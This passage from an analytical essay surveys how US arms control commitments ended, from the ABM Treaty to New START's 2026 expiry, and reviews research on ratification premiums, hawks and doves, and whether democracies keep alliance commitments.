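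Vladimir Putin called Bush's decision a mistake but responded calmly, and the two governments signed a short treaty on nuclear warheads during the notice period. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018, Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

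### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers was a political commitment. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee at the time that it had become practically impossible to get treaties through the Senate. Congress still required the president, through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran and wait while Congress considered it. A majority of the Senate opposed the deal, but its 58 votes fell short of the 60 needed to end debate, so the resolution against the deal never passed.

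The law gave Congress no similar right to object if a president left the deal. American sanctions on Iran were still law, and Barack Obama had kept his side of the deal by repeatedly waiving them. In October 2017, Trump refused to certify that the deal served American interests. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions through a faster procedure, but Congress did not do so. In May 2018, Trump restored them himself. He said that the deal's main limits would expire too soon, and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

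No notice period applied. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than the deal's ceiling of 3.67%. Joe Biden tried to revive the deal and failed. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a further war led to the June 2026 memorandum.

The 2015 review act was still in force then. The White House sent Congress the memorandum the day after Trump signed it, according to Arab News' *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress* (2026). Hollis noted some confusion about whether it had done so under the review act or the ordinary reporting rules. The memorandum left the hardest nuclear questions to a 60-day negotiation, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026).

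### The INF and Open Skies treaties

The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. From 2014, the American government accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation. In February 2019, Trump suspended American compliance and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. His officials cited the Russian missile and complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the same kinds of weapon.

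Democrats in Congress could not stop the withdrawal, so they tried to block funding for new missiles with ranges the treaty banned. The House voted to forbid the spending, but the final law only barred the government from buying or deploying the missiles for one year and let it continue to develop them. The United States tested one just over two weeks after the treaty ended in August 2019. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles first, but it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024 and announced in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by its promise.

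The Treaty on Open Skies let its members, more than 30 countries in Europe and North America, fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. It did not limit weapons. In May 2020, Trump gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian restrictions on flights, including over the Kaliningrad region.

Congress had anticipated a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice to the other members. Trump ignored the requirement, and the Justice Department's claim that the president has exclusive power to withdraw from treaties dates from this dispute. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action. The United States left in November 2020, Biden decided in 2021 not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021.

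### How New START ended

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011 for ten years. It could be extended once, for up to five more years, and Biden and Putin extended it in 2021.

New START had stopped working properly well before it expired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

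In autumn 2025, Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did the same and did not upset the nuclear balance, for example by building up missile defences. Trump called the idea "good" but never formally replied (Fakti, *Reuters*, 2026). Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging him to negotiate a successor. In January, Trump told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

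That day Trump called in a post for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026)). His officials wanted any new agreement to include China, whose arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL (2026)). China has refused to join such talks and still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

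The two governments did not agree to keep the limits informally either. When journalists asked about a possible six-month arrangement, the Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension would have to be formal. That would have been hard for Trump to deliver quickly, even if he had wanted to, because the treaty's only extension had been used and a new binding limit would have required either a Senate vote or an act of Congress under the 1961 law. Parallel statements like those of 1977 would have required neither. Later in February, a State Department official denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to observe the old limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

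Nothing has replaced the treaty. American officials met Russian and Chinese representatives separately in Geneva in late February. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial very critical of Trump, reported that no negotiations on limits were under way. The Russian government seemed to agree, as its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the day after the summit that there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries (RT's *Рябков* (2026)).

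### Did legal form make a difference?

One way to compare these commitments is to count how many times the White House changed parties before a new president ended each one or let it lapse.

| Commitment | Legal form | Period of US participation | Changes of party it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 1972–2002 | 3 |
| INF Treaty | Treaty | 1988–2019 | 3 |
| New START | Treaty | 2011–2026 | 2 |
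| Open Skies | Treaty | 2002–2020 | 1 |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | 2015–2018 | 0 |

The treaties clearly lasted longer, but their legal form may not be the reason. Obama made the Iran deal without a treaty because he could not have won the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Weak support at home thus explains why the deal was not a treaty, and probably explains most of why it ended so soon. The table also includes only commitments that ended, and only one of them was non-binding.

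SALT II, an arms treaty that Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, suggests that an agreement's legal form matters less than it appears from the table. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986, including more than five years under Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it. Each side could see that the other would build more weapons if the limits ended.

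A change of party looks at least as important as legal form. All five commitments in the table ended under a Republican who had succeeded a Democrat. This fits Rathbun's view that Republicans are warier of binding commitments, but Republican presidents also negotiated the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. The five endings also occurred under only two presidents, Bush and Trump.

Legal form did affect how each commitment ended. Treaty partners had six months' warning of withdrawal from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and Iran had none. As in the first section's example, notice gives a state some time to rebuild what it gave up, but it did not change the decision to withdraw from any of the three treaties.

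Whether a commitment lapses when a president does nothing may matter just as much. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, so Bush and Trump had to withdraw openly and defend their reasons. New START would end unless both governments agreed on something new, and the Iran deal required a president to keep renewing waivers. A hostile or merely indifferent successor could let either lapse. States that want a commitment to last should therefore pay attention to its expiry date as well as to whether it is a treaty.

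American law also makes it easier to return to a political commitment than to a treaty. Biden could have rejoined the Iran deal without a Senate vote, though he needed Iran to agree on terms. Whether a president could rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote is uncertain. Some lawyers at Brookings thought the Senate's original consent might still be valid, because a president cannot cancel it by withdrawing from the treaty. Others doubted this, and no president has tested the idea in court.

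## Which presidents can get an arms control treaty through the Senate?

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president who wants one with a rival country almost always needs votes from the other party. Americans use the saying "only Nixon could go to China" for this kind of problem. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing Communism, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it when he went to Beijing in 1972 to begin repairing relations with China's Communist government.

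Political scientists call politicians like Nixon hawks. Hawks value military advantage over a rival, relative to other uses of resources, more than doves do. Republicans have usually been more hawkish than Democrats on arms control, though both parties have had exceptions.

### The hawk's advantage

The usual explanation for Nixon's advantage is that presidents have intelligence reports and expert advice that voters lack. When a dove proposes an agreement with a rival, voters can't tell whether he has good evidence about the rival or would have proposed it anyway. A hawk is reluctant to cooperate, so his proposal suggests that the evidence is good.

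Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival is equally likely to keep or break an agreement. A dove seeks one 90% of the time if the rival would keep it and 70% of the time if the rival would break it. For a hawk, the figures are 60% and 10%. A voter who hears the dove propose an agreement should put the chance that the rival would keep it at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. If the hawk makes the same proposal, the chance is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. The hawk is more believable, but he also doesn't seek 40% of the agreements that the rival would keep.

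Hawks may also gain politically from making peace. Like Kydd, Schultz (2005) used a two-round model in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, to study the politics of cooperating with a distrusted rival. According to Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Schultz argues that diplomacy moves the leader of a hawkish party towards the political centre, which may please the typical voter. A dove may instead have an incentive to act tough so that opponents can't call him weak.

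In survey experiments, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that voters had more confidence in a peace initiative when it came from a hawk. They were also more likely to see a hawk who pursued peace as a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the initiative succeeded or failed.

Yet Democratic presidents have won Senate approval for several arms control treaties, so being a dove doesn't make approval impossible. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) therefore ask how much more a dove has to concede to get it. They think that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China too, but would have had to concede more.

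### Why senators doubt a dove

The model has three Americans: the president, an expert in the Senate, and the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. The president and the expert know whether the rival will keep a proposed treaty, but the pivotal senator does not. The president proposes a treaty, the expert decides whether to endorse it, and the pivotal senator votes.

Each of them values an outcome at:

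(1 − *m*) + *g*·*m*/(*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the United States spends on military effort, and *f* is the same share for the rival. The first part of the formula is what the United States has left for everything else. The second part is the American share of whatever the two countries are competing over, multiplied by *g*. The value of *g* measures how much the person cares about that competition, and it is higher for a hawk than for a dove.

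In their mathematical supplement, Kreps and colleagues show that a person's preferred level of effort is √(*g*·*f*) − *f*. If *f* is 0.1, a dove with a *g* of 0.4 prefers an effort of 0.10, while a hawk with a *g* of 0.9 prefers 0.20. (Strictly, the model requires the dove's *g* to be slightly above 0.4, but this hardly changes the result.) If the United States currently spends 0.15, the hawk would like to spend more, while the dove would like to cut spending by a third and would do so even without a treaty.

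This is why senators doubt him. Suppose a treaty would reduce American effort from 0.15 to 0.10 and the rival's from 0.10 to 0.08, and the rival will not accept a smaller American cut. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.10. With a very hawkish expert, whose *g* is 1.8, the formula gives these values:

| | *g* | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
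| Pivotal senator | 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Expert | 1.8 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The dovish president prefers the treaty to no treaty even if he knows that the rival will cheat, so the senator learns nothing from his signature about whether the rival will comply. She would gain 0.01 if the rival kept the treaty and lose 0.04 if the rival broke it, so she should vote yes only if she is at least 80% sure that the rival will keep it. If she is 60% sure, she will reject the dove's treaty.

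She would approve the same treaty from a president who shares her preferences, because he would not have signed it unless he knew that the rival would comply. In this example, any president with a *g* between 0.5 and about 1.1 would sign only on that condition. A president with a higher *g* would not sign the treaty at all. Only moderate hawks therefore have the hawk's advantage, because they dislike arms cuts enough to be believed but not so much that they refuse every agreement.

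A dove without an endorsement can propose cuts small enough for the expert to support, if the rival will accept them. Otherwise he can propose deeper cuts and risk defeat. The pivotal senator has to reject some of these treaties, even though some are safe, because if she always approved them, a dove would bring her the unsafe ones too.

### Why a bought endorsement can still inform

The dove's other option is to give the expert something in return for support. Kreps and colleagues show that an endorsement won this way can still be good evidence, provided the other senators can see what the president gave for it.

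In the table, the expert always prefers no treaty, but a treaty leaves her 0.03 worse off if the rival complies and 0.13 worse off if it cheats. She will therefore endorse a safe treaty in return for something worth 0.03 to her, but she will demand 0.13 to endorse an unsafe one. A senator who sees her accept 0.03 can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though she bargained over her endorsement. The president would not give her 0.13 to hide that a treaty is unsafe, because an unsafe treaty is worth only 0.01 more to him than no treaty.

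To get an arms control treaty approved, a dovish president must make extra concessions at home, called the ratification premium. In this case, a safe treaty is worth about 0.032 more to him than no treaty, so a premium of 0.03 is just worth accepting.

In return for an expert's endorsement, a president is most likely to offer military spending that the treaty doesn't limit. An expert who endorsed a nuclear treaty in return for a bridge in her state would find it hard to convince anyone that she had judged the treaty on its merits. But the extra military spending partly offsets the treaty, so a dovish president may sign a treaty with deep cuts and still reduce American military effort by less than those cuts.

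To learn anything from what the expert demands in return for her support, senators also have to know roughly what she would normally demand. If a senator who has always wanted more missiles asks for many of them, her colleagues may not know whether she distrusts the rival or is just taking advantage of the opportunity. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone knows how hawkish the expert is.

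### The voting record

Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945. These are eight of them:

| Agreement | Party of the president who signed it | Senate vote | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Democrat | 80–19 | 1963 |
| SALT I freeze on offensive launchers | Republican | 88–2 | 1972 |
| SALT II | Democrat | None; withdrawn | 1980 |
| INF Treaty | Republican | 93–5 | 1988 |
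| START II | Republican | 87–4 | 1996 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Democrat | 48–51 | 1999 |
| SORT | Republican | 95–0 | 2003 |
| New START | Democrat | 71–26 | 2010 |

(For SORT, their own table has 94–0, but their account of the debate gives 95–0.)

Republican presidents signed nine of the 15 agreements and Democrats signed six. All nine Republican agreements eventually won approval, compared with four of the six Democratic ones. This difference could easily be luck, since two failures distributed at random among the 15 agreements would both be Democratic one time in seven.

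No arms control agreement that a Republican president signed drew more than six Senate votes against it. The Senate voted on five that Democrats had signed, and four of those drew at least 15 votes against.

The signing president's party is an imperfect guide to who can win Senate approval, because some agreements took years to reach a vote. Nixon signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990. George H. W. Bush signed START II, but the Senate approved it under Bill Clinton. Democratic presidents may also have asked senators to accept stricter limits. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Clinton signed, would have banned all nuclear test explosions, and 93% of the Republican senators who voted opposed it. Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements in detail to find out what presidents gave senators in return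 for their votes.

### SALT I and SALT II

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements under Nixon in 1972, the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers, known together as SALT I. Critics complained that the freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers, though the United States kept a technical lead.

Democrats held 55 of the 100 Senate seats, but by January 1972 the White House was hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose an agreement. Nixon's hardest bargaining was with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, whose support any arms control treaty needs. They wanted new weapons in return, and Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the Chiefs had asked. Nixon had requested extra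 money for Trident before he signed the agreements.

The most influential hawk in the Senate was Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State. Nixon won him over by backing an amendment that called for equal limits in the next treaty. Nixon's aides worried less about conservative Republicans. One aide, Alexander Haig, told Kissinger that the conservatives had "nowhere else to go".

Jimmy Carter had a much harder time. He had said in his inaugural address that he hoped to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he soon cancelled the B-1 bomber. When he signed SALT II in June 1979, opponents could connect the treaty to what they saw as a general neglect of defence. Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, had calculated in November 1978 that he would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

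The White House won over the Joint Chiefs and then looked for a hawkish senator to endorse the treaty. Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, was planning to run for president and also opposed it. That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia whom other senators regarded as an expert on defence. Lawton Chiles, a Democrat from Florida, said SALT was so complicated that it "hurts your head", so most senators looked for somebody they could trust.

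That summer, Nunn made his support for the treaty conditional on raising defence spending by at least 4% to 5% a year after inflation. Carter was planning 3%. He publicly refused Nunn's demand in July, partly because he did not want to spend more than the Pentagon had requested. Three other senators had already warned him not to violate the spirit of the treaty by buying weapons that it did not cover. Carter partly relented in October, and on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4%.

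By then, other events had made the treaty harder to defend. In August, a dispute over whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was a combat unit became public. This delayed the hearings and raised doubts about American intelligence. In November, Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. At the end of December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

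Kreps and colleagues think Carter nearly succeeded. They quote the historian of the debate, Dan Caldwell, who believed the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the second half of August. This is hard to check, and some evidence is against it. The Foreign Relations Committee supported the treaty by only nine votes to six, which is less than two-thirds. Nunn was reportedly leaning towards a yes vote, but five days after Carter's announcement he and 18 other senators signed a letter about the United States' declining military position relative to the Soviet Union.

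Nunn also fits the model less well than he seems to. Kreps and colleagues measure hawkishness with left–right voting scores, which place him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. In the model, an endorser in that position supports any treaty the pivotal senator would accept, without needing anything in return. The most likely explanation is that the scores understate how hawkish he was on defence, because they are based mainly on votes on other subjects.

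The case does show that a dove's concessions can be real. To satisfy Nunn, Carter agreed to defense spending he had not wanted, whereas Nixon mostly gave the Joint Chiefs weapons he already wanted.

### SORT and New START

The second pair came after the Cold War. In 2002, George W. Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), in which the United States and Russia promised to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each within ten years. The negotiations took five months. SORT had no inspections of its own and relied on those of the earlier START I treaty.

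The main criticism came from Democrats who thought SORT too weak. Senator John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". He proposed stronger verification, but the Senate rejected this 50 to 45, after Joseph Biden joined the Republican Richard Lugar in supporting the treaty without amendments. Bush's officials replied that the existing inspections were enough and that relations with Russia were good. Senators won few concessions from the administration because the doves among them preferred a weak treaty to none.

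Barack Obama expected a similarly easy vote for New START, which he signed in 2010. The treaty set a lower limit on deployed warheads than SORT, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so by some measures SORT had cut more. Neither treaty required either side to destroy warheads. The main difference was the new inspection system in New START, which gave senators more to examine.

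Obama needed at least nine Republican votes. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, recalled that senators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could", whereas Bush could have asked them to take his word for it. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, made almost exactly the argument in the model when he said that someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively on them.

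Republicans treated Jon Kyl of Arizona as their expert, and officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama offered $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years, but Kyl still turned against the treaty.

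Obama kept the offer open and gained another endorser, Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican. He also recruited supporters outside the Senate, including former secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents. In a letter to the Senate, he promised that the treaty would not limit missile defences. The Senate approved it in December by 71 votes to 26. The New York Times observed that no Russian–American arms control treaty had ever come into force after so much opposition in the final vote.

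Only part of the $85 billion was a ratification premium, which is the difference between what a president spends and what he would have spent without the treaty. Obama accepted that the arsenal needed modernising, so he would have spent some of the money anyway. He said that the funds went beyond what he would have preferred, but nobody knows by how much, because what a president would otherwise have spent is always a guess.

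Russia also invaded Georgia in 2008, between the two votes, which gave senators a reason to be more cautious in 2010 whoever was president. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge this. The comparison supports their theory, but it can't show how much of Obama's difficulty came from his reputation rather than from Russia's behaviour.

Doves make many concessions, yet voters still think of them as doves. Kreps and colleagues suggest that this is because people notice the treaty and miss the payments. Shortly before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty itself, so they can hardly have known much about the payments.

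### Polarization raises the price

A senator may oppose a treaty because she distrusts the rival, or because she doesn't want to give a president from the other party a success. In the model, the second motive is a reward for defeating the treaty, and it has the same effect as greater hawkishness. An observer can't tell from a no vote which motive the senator had.

In the example, even a small partisan reward can stop the treaty. Suppose the pivotal senator and the expert would each gain 0.005 from its defeat. The senator would then need to be 90% sure of the rival instead of 80%, and the expert would require 0.035 instead of 0.03 to endorse a safe treaty. The treaty is worth only 0.032 to the president, so he would give up, although 0.03 would have been enough in a less partisan Senate.

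Kreps and colleagues conclude that as the parties move apart, more presidents look like doves to the pivotal senator. Those presidents, they argue, have to make more concessions to win ratification, and can get only smaller arms cuts through the Senate. Some will decide that the concessions are too great and use an executive agreement or a political commitment instead, as Obama did with Iran.

The voting record suggests that polarization may have made approval harder mainly for Democratic presidents, as the model predicts. In 1963, 83% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans who voted supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In 1999, every Democrat who voted supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but only 7% of Republicans did. Yet in 1996, all the Democrats and 91% of the Republicans who voted had supported START II, which a Republican president had signed. With so few treaties, though,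 one unusual vote can create or remove a trend.

### What the rival might do

In this model, the foreign state offers a fixed concession, demands a minimum in return, and ignores everything that happens in Washington afterwards. A real government might refuse to sign if it expected the president to win votes by funding new weapons that made its own cuts unsafe. Kreps and colleagues note that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia seems to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. But such deals with senators can still cause trouble later. Obama promised senators in 2010 that missile defence would remain unrestricted, and fifteen years later Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing New START's limits depended partly on American restraint in missile defence.

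A rival that follows American politics might also concede more to a dovish president. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a hard-to-please legislature can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that it will reject a weak deal. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a rival has reason to concede more to a dove with a hawkish opposition, since a dove who gets nothing from the negotiations may lose office to a hawk. The foreign government might therefore bear part of the ratification premium, but probably not all of it, because senators can always ask for more once the treaty is signed.

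A hawk may also be less convincing abroad than at home. Mattes and Weeks tested this in 2021 in two surveys of more than 2,000 Americans each. Respondents read about an imaginary future in which Russia's leader closed one of its Arctic military bases. Some read that he had a reputation for preferring military solutions, others that he preferred diplomacy. When the United States was the stronger power in the region, about 30% wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger, fewer than 20% wanted to do so for either leader. In both surveys, people were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. Closing most of the bases instead of one did not significantly narrow the gap between the two leaders.

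So the same reputation can help a leader with his own voters and hurt him with the other side's. Goldfien argues that which effect matters more depends on whether the leader faces elections. An elected leader has to persuade the public, so hawks have the advantage in democracies. A dictator depends less on public support, and the officials who could remove him usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge an agreement for themselves. His reputation with the public therefore matters less than how much he wants an agreement, which gives doves the advantage in autocracies. By this argument, the most promising pair for reaching an agreement would be an elected hawk and an unelected dove.

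His two cases are Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Gorbachev replaced his veteran foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and surrounded himself with people who favored cooperation, apparently without worrying about public opinion. In 1986, Nixon advised Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Sadat believed that a hard-liner like Begin could persuade Israelis to give up land for peace. Just before Israel's parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75% of Israelis supported them.

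These accounts show that the leaders understood each other's position at home and took advantage of it. They can't show that other combinations of leaders do worse, because Goldfien chose two successes with the same combination. He says the next step is to look at all rivalries, including those that never ended. He may also underestimate the risk that a dove runs in an autocracy. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 even though they were well informed about foreign affairs.

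## Do democracies keep their security commitments better than other states?

Democracies could be better than dictatorships at keeping security commitments, because voters can remove a leader who breaks one, and most dictators don't answer to voters. But elections also remove leaders who would have kept their commitments, and sometimes replace them with people who campaigned against those commitments.

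### Why a democracy's promise might be easier to believe

Audience costs are the political damage leaders suffer at home for breaking a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon described them in a 1994 article on international crises. Leaders who threaten war in public and then back down look weak or foolish to their own people, so they have a reason not to make threats they won't carry out. Fearon thought that democratic leaders would usually suffer more for backing down, which would make their threats more believable. Other scholars have since applied the argument to treaties and alliances.

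Voters may have a selfish reason to punish a leader who breaks an agreement. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* describes a model in which foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who cheats for as long as he stays in office. Suppose he has three years left, and his country would gain 4 a year from renewed cooperation. His citizens should replace him if they would lose less than 12 by doing so, even if they liked what he gained by cheating. Citizens lose far less by voting out a president than by overthrowing a dictator, so an elected leader has more reason to fear being removed.

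Legislatures may also make promises more credible. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argues that when a legislature takes part in making an agreement, foreign governments learn early whether it will pass the laws and provide the money the agreement requires.

Finally, democracies are easier to monitor. Charles Lipson counts this openness among their advantages in *Reliable Partners* (2003). The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992. The United States also broke a promise when it finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. But Congress and local newspapers had argued about the delays for years, so other governments knew roughly how far behind it was.

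### Do voters punish broken promises?

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response to an imaginary invasion of one country by another. Some read that the president stayed out, while others read that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he made the empty threat, even though the outcome of the invasion was the same.

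Stephen Chaudoin tested reactions to a broken agreement more directly in *Promises or Policies?* (2014), by asking Americans about trade barriers. People without firm views on trade reacted badly when they learned that the barriers would violate an international agreement. People with firm views, on either side, mostly judged the policy and cared little about the violation. So a leader may lose almost no support by breaking an agreement that his supporters dislike.

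Alliances seem to matter more to the public. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, cite experiments in which people were much more willing to fight for an ally than for another country, and gave the need to keep the alliance promise as their reason. Chiba and colleagues do not expect most voters to know what an alliance treaty says, but they expect opposition politicians to tell voters in a crisis and to accuse the leader of abandoning a friend.

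These experiments mostly concern leaders who go back on their own word, or on their country's word in general. A new president who rejects his predecessor's agreement faces different incentives. Donald Trump attacked the Iran deal throughout his 2016 campaign, so his supporters were more likely to punish him for keeping it than for leaving. Even if audience costs gave Iran good reason to expect Obama to keep his promise, they gave it little reason to expect the same of the next president.

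### What happens when majorities change?

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) argue that changing majorities can make democracies less reliable. This can happen even if no voter changes his mind. Suppose an ally is under attack, and a parliament with three equal groups can fight, send weapons or stay out:

| Group | Best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fight | Send weapons | Stay out |
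| B | Send weapons | Stay out | Fight |
| C | Stay out | Fight | Send weapons |

Groups A and C would rather fight than send weapons, A and B would rather send weapons than stay out, and B and C would rather stay out than fight. Whatever the parliament has promised, two-thirds of its members prefer something else, and the result depends on who decides which options to put to a vote, a problem that a dictator with settled preferences does not have.

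Real parliaments have rules and parties that limit this kind of instability, so the example shows only that it is possible. Changes of leader offer a better test. New leaders are most likely to change policy if they depend on different social groups from their predecessors, as when a party backed by unions replaces one backed by business. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined whether states kept their alliances after such changes between 1919 and 1989. Alliances were more likely to end early after such a change in non-democracies, but the change made little difference in democracies.

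Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, studied votes at the UN General Assembly and again found that a change in the leader's supporters mattered more in non-democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, attribute this to how democracies choose leaders and make policy. To win elections, a party usually needs some voters from the other side, and a new leader who wants to change course has to get past legislators, courts and officials. A dictator who takes power with new backers faces fewer obstacles.

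This is good evidence against the idea that elections generally make democracies erratic. It fits the recent American record less well, since all five of the arms control and nuclear commitments compared earlier ended under a president who had taken over from the other party. The alliance data stop in 1989, before most of those endings and before much of the growth in American polarization. Presidents could also end these commitments without asking Congress, so the rules that usually restrain a new leader were weak in the cases where partners most needed them.

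### How often do allies keep their word?

Two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured their commitments in only about a quarter of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this was far too low because the earlier researchers had largely ignored what the treaties required. Many alliances apply only to a named enemy or region, and many do not oblige anyone to fight. Leeds and colleagues compared what states did with what they had promised, and found that they honoured their commitments in 74.5% of cases.

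*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003, and the figure fell again. The newest estimate comes from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), which uses several ways of counting.

| Study | Period | Share of commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
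| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) | About two centuries | About two-thirds |

Much of the disagreement is about the years after the Second World War. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states honoured 66% of commitments before 1945 and only 22% afterwards. The 2025 estimate is also lower for the later period, especially for alliances with many members, but the 2025 paper attributes this to a small number of closely related cases. The lower figures are not enough to conclude that states in general became less honest after 1945.

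A change in who gets attacked could also produce the drop. All these studies count only alliances tested by war. Suppose 90 of 100 alliances are so convincing that nobody attacks their members. Enemies attack members of the other ten, and five of those alliances keep their promises. A researcher would report a rate of 50%, although allies would have fought in 95 of the 100 cases. If alliances got better at preventing war after 1945, those still tested by war would be an increasingly poor sample of all alliances.

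*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) points to a strange result of this method. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States did not fulfil a single alliance commitment after 1945. One of the cases is the 1958 crisis in which China shelled islands held by the government on Taiwan. The United States sent a large naval force and escorted supply ships most of the way to the islands. It did not join the fighting, so it failed under a rule that requires an ally to enter the war, even though its treaty with Taiwan did not clearly cover those islands.

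Small details in a treaty can decide whether a state counts as having kept its commitment. The United States limited its commitment under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to cases of Communist aggression, so that treaty did not require it to help Pakistan when Pakistan fought India in 1971. But Storm notes that a separate 1959 agreement between the United States and Pakistan did apply.

Researchers disagree about whether democracies keep their security commitments better than other states. Chiba and colleagues list several studies in which democracies were less likely to break their commitments, including Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003). Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether states intervened for their allies and concluded that democracies were less reliable.

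Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, found no difference in reliability between democracies and other states once they took account of how states develop. Countries with settled borders and few dangerous neighbours are more likely to become democracies and less likely to face wars that make alliance promises hard to keep. Democracies' good record may therefore be due more to their location than to their elections. Gibler and Nieman also found that alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable, whoever signed them.

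### Do states only sign what they already mean to do?

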